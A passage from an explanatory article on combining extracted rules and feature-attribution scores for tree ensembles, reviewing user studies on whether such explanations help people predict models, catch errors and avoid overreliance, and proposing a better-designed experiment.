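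A merged rule can also make the opposite error and include a feature that the model never uses. In the example with two rules based on duration, every long loan was also large, and the version of SHAP that follows correlations split the credit between duration and amount. CFIRE would therefore put both features in its rule for long loans. A fidelity test on past applicants would not reveal the mistake. The merged rule would match SHAP in treating the amount as important, even though the tree's own rules don't use it.

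For tree ensembles, it makes sense to keep at least one set of rules extracted without using the scores, such as those from inTrees or TE2Rules. A merged rule set can still be a useful summary, and for a neural network it may be the only practical way to get rules. Sovrano recommends treating extracted rules as hypotheses and testing them by changing the inputs. In the loan example, one query would be enough to contradict the merged rule, because a small loan over 36 months would still get a prediction of 0.60, which under the rule only large loans get.

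## Whether seeing both views helps people judge a model

A person who sees rules and scores together might understand a model better, or might only feel that they do. User studies measure several different outcomes, and an explanation can improve one without improving the others:

- **Predicting the model:** the person says what the model will output for a new or altered case. For the loan tree, they might say what would happen to P's prediction if P asked for 20 months.
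- **Spotting errors:** the person notices that a prediction is wrong, or that the model has learned something it shouldn't have.
- **Appropriate reliance:** the person follows the model when it is right and overrules it when it is wrong. Researchers call following a wrong prediction overreliance.
- **Feeling of understanding:** the person says that the model or the explanation makes sense to them, usually on a rating scale.

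The first three concern performance, and the last is an opinion. Decision accuracy alone doesn't separate them, because someone who always follows a model that is right 80% of the time will also be right 80% of the time without catching any of its errors.

User studies give some reason to expect that seeing both views helps. The survey *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) mentions several in which a global or a local explanation alone did not let people fully understand the AI. But those studies don't establish that adding the other kind would have been enough.

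### Three experts try XALIGN

Kathirgamanathan and colleagues evaluated XALIGN, which overlays rule counts on average scores, by interviewing three experts separately. Two were visualisation specialists who knew feature scores well, and the third worked with data from the ICON weather model. Each expert learned to read the display on the German Credit dataset, then thought aloud while exploring the forest trained on weather data and rated several statements on a five-point scale.

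All three experts agreed that they could identify the features driving the predictions and that the display would help them avoid trusting a model too much. Only one agreed with the statement "I understand why the model made this prediction", while the other two were unsure. The experts found it easier to see which features mattered than to work out how features combined, as expected given that each row of the display covers a single feature.

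The weather expert also had more trouble linking the rules to the scores than the two visualisation specialists did. That is awkward for a workflow that relies on domain knowledge to resolve conflicts, because the weather expert had the most of that knowledge. The experts suggested adding a written summary, and two of them expected to get more out of the display with practice.

The favourable results are all opinions. The interview tasks checked whether the experts could read the display, not whether they could predict the forest's output or catch its mistakes. For comparison, nobody used only the rules or only the scores. To test the claim about over-trust, the researchers would have to show people some wrong predictions and count how many they accepted.

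### A composite of four explanations

An older study, *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020), did measure performance with a combined explanation. It tested 32 students on neural networks that classified people's incomes and the sentiment of movie reviews. Some students saw LIME scores, some saw rules from Anchors, and others saw both, along with a similar example and a change to the input that would flip the prediction.

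In one test, students studied 16 examples with the network's predictions, then predicted its output for new cases. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicted the network's output for the same new cases again. In the other test, students saw a case with the network's prediction and had to predict its output for an altered version, first without an explanation of the original prediction and then with one. Hase and Bansal included equal numbers of right and wrong predictions by the network, so students couldn't do well just by guessing the true answer.

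Before seeing explanations, students were right about 71% of the time for incomes and 63% for reviews. The table shows the change afterwards in percentage points, with 95% margins of error, for both tests combined:

| Explanation | Incomes | Movie reviews |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +11.3 ± 8.8 | +1.0 ± 9.6 |
| Anchors | +5.0 ± 8.6 | +1.7 ± 9.4 |
| Composite | +0.3 ± 10.3 | +3.8 ± 11.1 |

Only LIME's gain on the income data was statistically significant. The composite included LIME but showed almost no gain on the same data, so the other three explanations may have distracted students from LIME. The evidence for this is weak, because the gap between LIME and the composite is 11 points, with a margin of error of roughly 14.

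The composite did somewhat better for altered cases (+7.4 points) than for new ones (−2.1), although neither change was significant. Students could see the explanation while working on the altered cases but had to rely on memory for the new ones. Some complained that this was difficult, and four explanations per example are a lot to remember.

This study can't show whether rules and scores work well together, because the composite also contained two other explanations. Some groups were also very small, with as few as three completed tests for a given explanation and dataset.

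### Rules and weights from memory

The role of memory is clearer in a much larger study by Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*. They trained neural networks to grade wine and classify mushrooms, using six features for each. They then gave 340 people one of three kinds of explanation:

- a decision tree two or three levels deep
- a linear model with a weight for each feature
- a mixture, in which each explained trial showed either the tree or the weights at random

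The tree and the linear model each approximated the network and matched its prediction for 90% of the cases in the study. The linear model's weights were the same for every case, so they were simpler than SHAP or LIME scores, although people could multiply them by a case's values to get similar information.

Each person predicted the network's output for 40 cases, some with the explanation visible and others from memory. With the tree in view, people were right 78.7% of the time for mushrooms and 74.8% for wine. From memory, they were right 63.9% of the time for both. People who had learned the weights did about as well whether or not they could see them.

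Which explanation worked better also depended on the data. For wine, people who remembered the weights did better than those who remembered the tree, by 72.3% to 63.9%. For mushrooms, people who could see the tree did better than those who could see the weights, by 78.7% to 65.6%. Rawshan and colleagues suggest that this was partly because the mushroom data had less linear patterns, although the mushroom tree was also slightly smaller. Tree ensembles often contain strong interactions, so the mushroom result may be more relevant to them, which would favour keeping the rules on screen.

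People in the mixed group never saw the tree and the weights together, so the study tests switching between explanations rather than comparing them. Rawshan and colleagues report no significant advantage for this group over the other two. Their computer model of how participants reasoned favoured the tree for the mixed group even for wine, where judging by the weights was slightly more accurate. Using the tree was faster, at about 9 seconds per case compared with 11. If real people make the same choice, some users of a combined display may read only the half that takes less effort.

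In a second task, people had to flip the network's prediction by changing one feature. For wine, they succeeded in 43.6% of trials with the weights and 26.8% with the tree. For mushrooms, there was no significant difference. The wine result is some evidence against the view of Kathirgamanathan and colleagues that rules are more actionable than scores, which seemed reasonable because rules give exact thresholds.

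The problem is likely that the thresholds came from the approximating tree instead of the network. People with the tree made smaller changes, probably just enough to cross a threshold they remembered, but the network's boundary could be further away. Rules taken directly from a tree model don't have this problem, but a surrogate rule with a threshold of 26 months could lead P to ask for 25 and gain nothing.

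Rawshan and colleagues excluded another 300 people who failed a comprehension check, so the results apply only to people who can read such explanations. The study also had no group that never saw an explanation, and the trials without a visible explanation can't replace one because people had already studied an explanation by then.

### Disagreement as a warning

XALIGN's designers hope that visible conflicts will make people more careful. The best evidence for this idea comes from an experiment in which two models disagreed, not two explanations of one model. Reingold, Shen and Talati (2023), in *Dissenting Explanations*, asked 178 people to decide whether hotel reviews were real or fake. Everyone saw the same 20 reviews with the same model's predictions, eight of which were wrong. The participants were divided into four groups:

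- The first saw only the prediction.
- The second also saw highlighted words that LIME had identified as supporting the prediction.
- The third saw those words along with a second model's opposite prediction and its supporting words.
- The fourth saw the first model's prediction with the words for and against it.

People who saw the second model followed significantly fewer of the eight wrong predictions than people who saw a single supporting explanation. They also followed fewer than people who saw evidence for and against from one model. This suggests that the second model's disagreement made the difference, rather than the extra information alone.

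The fourth group is the more relevant comparison for a display of rules and scores. Rules and SHAP values can conflict over savings or age, but both explain the same prediction, so the user never sees another model recommend the opposite. Mixed evidence about one prediction may be a much weaker warning than an opposing recommendation.

Reingold and colleagues didn't include a group that saw the second model's opposing prediction without the highlighted words that explained it, so the disagreement alone could have produced the whole effect.

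The warning also did not make people significantly more accurate. Rejecting only wrong predictions should have raised their accuracy, so either the study was too small to detect the improvement or people also rejected more of the correct predictions. The study used only reviews on which the two models disagreed, so a conflicting prediction was always available. In normal use, the models disagreed on about 10% of reviews, and the method would give no warning when both made the same mistake.

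### Rules and scores for loan decisions

The most relevant comparison for tree ensembles is by Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*. They trained a random forest of 100 trees on loan applications and asked 288 people to accept or reject eight of them, after eight practice applications with feedback. One group had no AI help. A second saw the forest's prediction, its confidence and its overall accuracy of 83%. Four other groups saw this information plus one type of explanation:

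| Explanation | Correct decisions | Reliance on the forest | Mental effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP scores | odds 1.40 times the baseline (p = 0.035) | no clear effect | no clear effect |
| Rules from Anchors | no clear effect | no clear effect | no clear effect |
| Three similar applications | no clear effect | no clear effect | no clear effect |
| Three changed versions with a different outcome | odds 1.48 times the baseline (p = 0.015) | higher when the forest was right | lower when the forest was right |

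Neither gain in accuracy over the group with no AI help met the study's significance threshold of 0.01, which was strict because the researchers were testing several hypotheses. They had expected SHAP to produce the most accurate decisions, but the results didn't support this. The study therefore gives no firm reason to prefer scores to rules, or either of them to a prediction without an explanation.

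The changed versions, known as counterfactuals, looked the most promising. Further analysis suggests they helped mainly when the forest was wrong. They give the kind of information P could get from the loan tree's rules, such as the prediction for a shorter loan. An Anchors rule instead gives conditions under which the prediction stays the same, so the poor result for Anchors doesn't mean that a full list of rules would also do poorly.

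The forest's confidence affected people much more than the explanations did. High confidence more than tripled the odds that they would follow a prediction, and it lowered their ratings of the task's difficulty by 0.4 points on a seven-point scale. Averaging the results for individual loans, over everyone who saw the forest's predictions, gives these rates of agreement:

| Forest's confidence | Agreed when the forest was right | Agreed when the forest was wrong |
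|---|---|---|
| High | 88% | 79% |
| Low | 57% | 72% |

Across all eight loans, people evidently couldn't tell when to trust the forest. They agreed with 69% of its correct predictions and 77% of its wrong ones. Their own decisions were right 52% of the time, barely above chance, while always following the forest would have been right 62.5% of the time.

These averages come from only eight loans, and the forest was wrong with low confidence on just one of them. Cau and Spano also included more wrong predictions than the forest would normally make, so that they could study overreliance. Most participants had little experience with loans, so a credit officer might do better. But the results show how hard it can be to improve reliance by explaining predictions to people who lack other ways to check them.

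Cau and Spano recommend combining explanation types so that each makes up for the others' weaknesses. The proposal is reasonable, but no group in their study saw a combination.

### Earlier tests of rules

*Nothing Else Matters* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) made an early case for rules by comparing an early version of Anchors with LIME. Both methods explained the predictions of boosted models with 400 trees on income and hospital data, and simulated users applied each explanation to new cases. For any given share of cases covered, the rules gave more accurate predictions. A rule also makes clear which cases it covers, while a LIME user has to guess how far an explanation extends. The simulation assumed that users would always apply the rules correctly, which real people don't.

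Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, found that people who saw rules predicted a model's behaviour with higher precision and less effort than those who saw linear explanations or none. Precision here means how often people were right when they thought they could make a prediction, so it favours narrow rules. Suppose a rule covers 20 of 100 applicants and gives the right answer for 19 of them. Its precision is 95%, but someone who has to guess at random between two outcomes for the other 80 will get only about 59 of the 100 right.

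Hase and Bansal required an answer for every case for this reason. They also balanced right and wrong predictions, because the earlier test hadn't, and people could have succeeded in it by guessing the true answer. With both changes, the gain from Anchors was no longer clear.

*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues, 2020) also found that rules did little to improve people's own decisions. In the study, 300 people predicted either incomes or whether criminal defendants would reoffend. They were given no AI help, an AI prediction, or a prediction with an Anchors rule. For incomes, AI predictions improved accuracy, but adding the rule made no significant further difference. For reoffending, accuracy did not differ significantly between the three groups.

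Without a comparison group that saw only the AI's prediction, the income results would have seemed to show that explanations improve decisions. The rules also did not help people beat the AI. In the reoffending task, ten of the 50 people who saw only predictions were more accurate than the AI, compared with three of the 50 who also saw rules.

Explanations may also lead people to accept wrong predictions, but the evidence is mixed. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) cites several studies in which explanations increased reliance whether or not the AI was correct. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reports that rules and examples often had this effect. But Alufaisan and colleagues found no sign that rules made people follow the AI more often. In the hotel study, a single explanation also didn't increase agreement with wrong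 predictions.

Rules are more dangerous when they misdescribe the model. Lakkaraju and Bastani found in *How Do I Fool You?* (2020) that misleading rule summaries could raise people's trust in a bad model. A second view should be most useful when a summary hides something, as the short rejection rule for the loan tree hides age. But it would help only if people noticed that the two views differed and understood what the difference meant.

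### Ratings are a poor guide

Many claims about combined explanations rest on people's opinions of them, which can be quite different from how well people perform with them. In Hase and Bansal's study, students rated the composite 5.1 out of 7 on average for incomes, close to LIME's 5.4, even though it hardly improved their predictions. Higher ratings also didn't reliably go with correct answers. For incomes, an increase in rating from 4 to 5 was associated with an estimated change in accuracy of between −2.6 and +5.3 percentage points.

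Cau and Spano found a similar mismatch. People rated counterfactuals as harder to understand than SHAP scores, although counterfactuals had more promising results for accuracy. Based on ratings alone, the researchers would probably have rejected counterfactuals, even though they most deserved another test.

People are also poor judges of what an explanation has taught them. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) tested people on questions that an explanation answered and others it didn't. Those who understood the explanations better weren't necessarily better at knowing when to be confident. For example, someone who understands P's SHAP value for duration might feel sure that a 30-month loan would lower the prediction, although that value doesn't show whether it would.

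Seeing the rules as well could correct this kind of mistake, or make it worse if people take agreement between the views as proof that the model is right. The three XALIGN experts only predicted that they would trust a model less, so their prediction is worth testing.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies compares people who see rules, scores, both or neither for the same tree ensemble with known faults. Such an experiment would need to assign people randomly to these four groups and show everyone the same predictions and information about the model's confidence. The rules should come from the ensemble's own trees, and the scores should use fixed background data, so that differences between groups don't come from a poor surrogate or a badly chosen setting.

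The faults should include some that are easier to see in one view than in the other. Several versions of the loan tree could serve as a pilot before a test on a full forest:

| Version of the model | What the rules show | What the average scores show |
|---|---|---|
| Treats loans over 12 months as risky, instead of over 24 | the wrong threshold | a jump in the wrong place, if the bins are narrow enough |
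| Penalises low savings only on short loans | the wrong combination | that low savings raise the risk, but not for which loans |
| Relies heavily on an irrelevant feature | the feature, perhaps among many others | a large effect |
| Has no fault, but LIME uses a misleading bin edge | the correct threshold | an apparent conflict with the rules |

The last version matters because a combined display could make people suspicious of every model. Someone who reports a fault in every model will catch all the real faults, so the researchers should count false alarms as well as correct detections. They should also check whether people can identify the fault or only sense that there is one.

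Each person should also predict the model's output for new cases, first with the explanations visible and then with them hidden, and decide whether to follow each of a set of its predictions, half of them right and half wrong. They would rate their understanding and trust last. The results would show whether people who feel they understand the model can find its faults.

Showing both views also gives people more to read, which may slow them down. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* describes a study of 100 people in which larger explanations made people slower and less satisfied. The experiment should therefore record how long people take. It could also repeat the comparison with a fixed time limit, because a better result for the combined display might only mean that people spent longer on the task.

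The groups would have to be fairly large. If 40% of people shown one view found a model's fault, and 60% of people shown both views did, a standard calculation gives about 95 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the rates were 50% and 60%, each group would need about 385. Recruiting that many credit officers or weather scientists would be difficult, but having each person judge several models would reduce the number needed.

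A study should mainly compare the combined display with whichever single view works better. If people who see both views only outperform those who see no explanation, that doesn't show that combining the views helps, because the rules or the scores alone might have done just as well.
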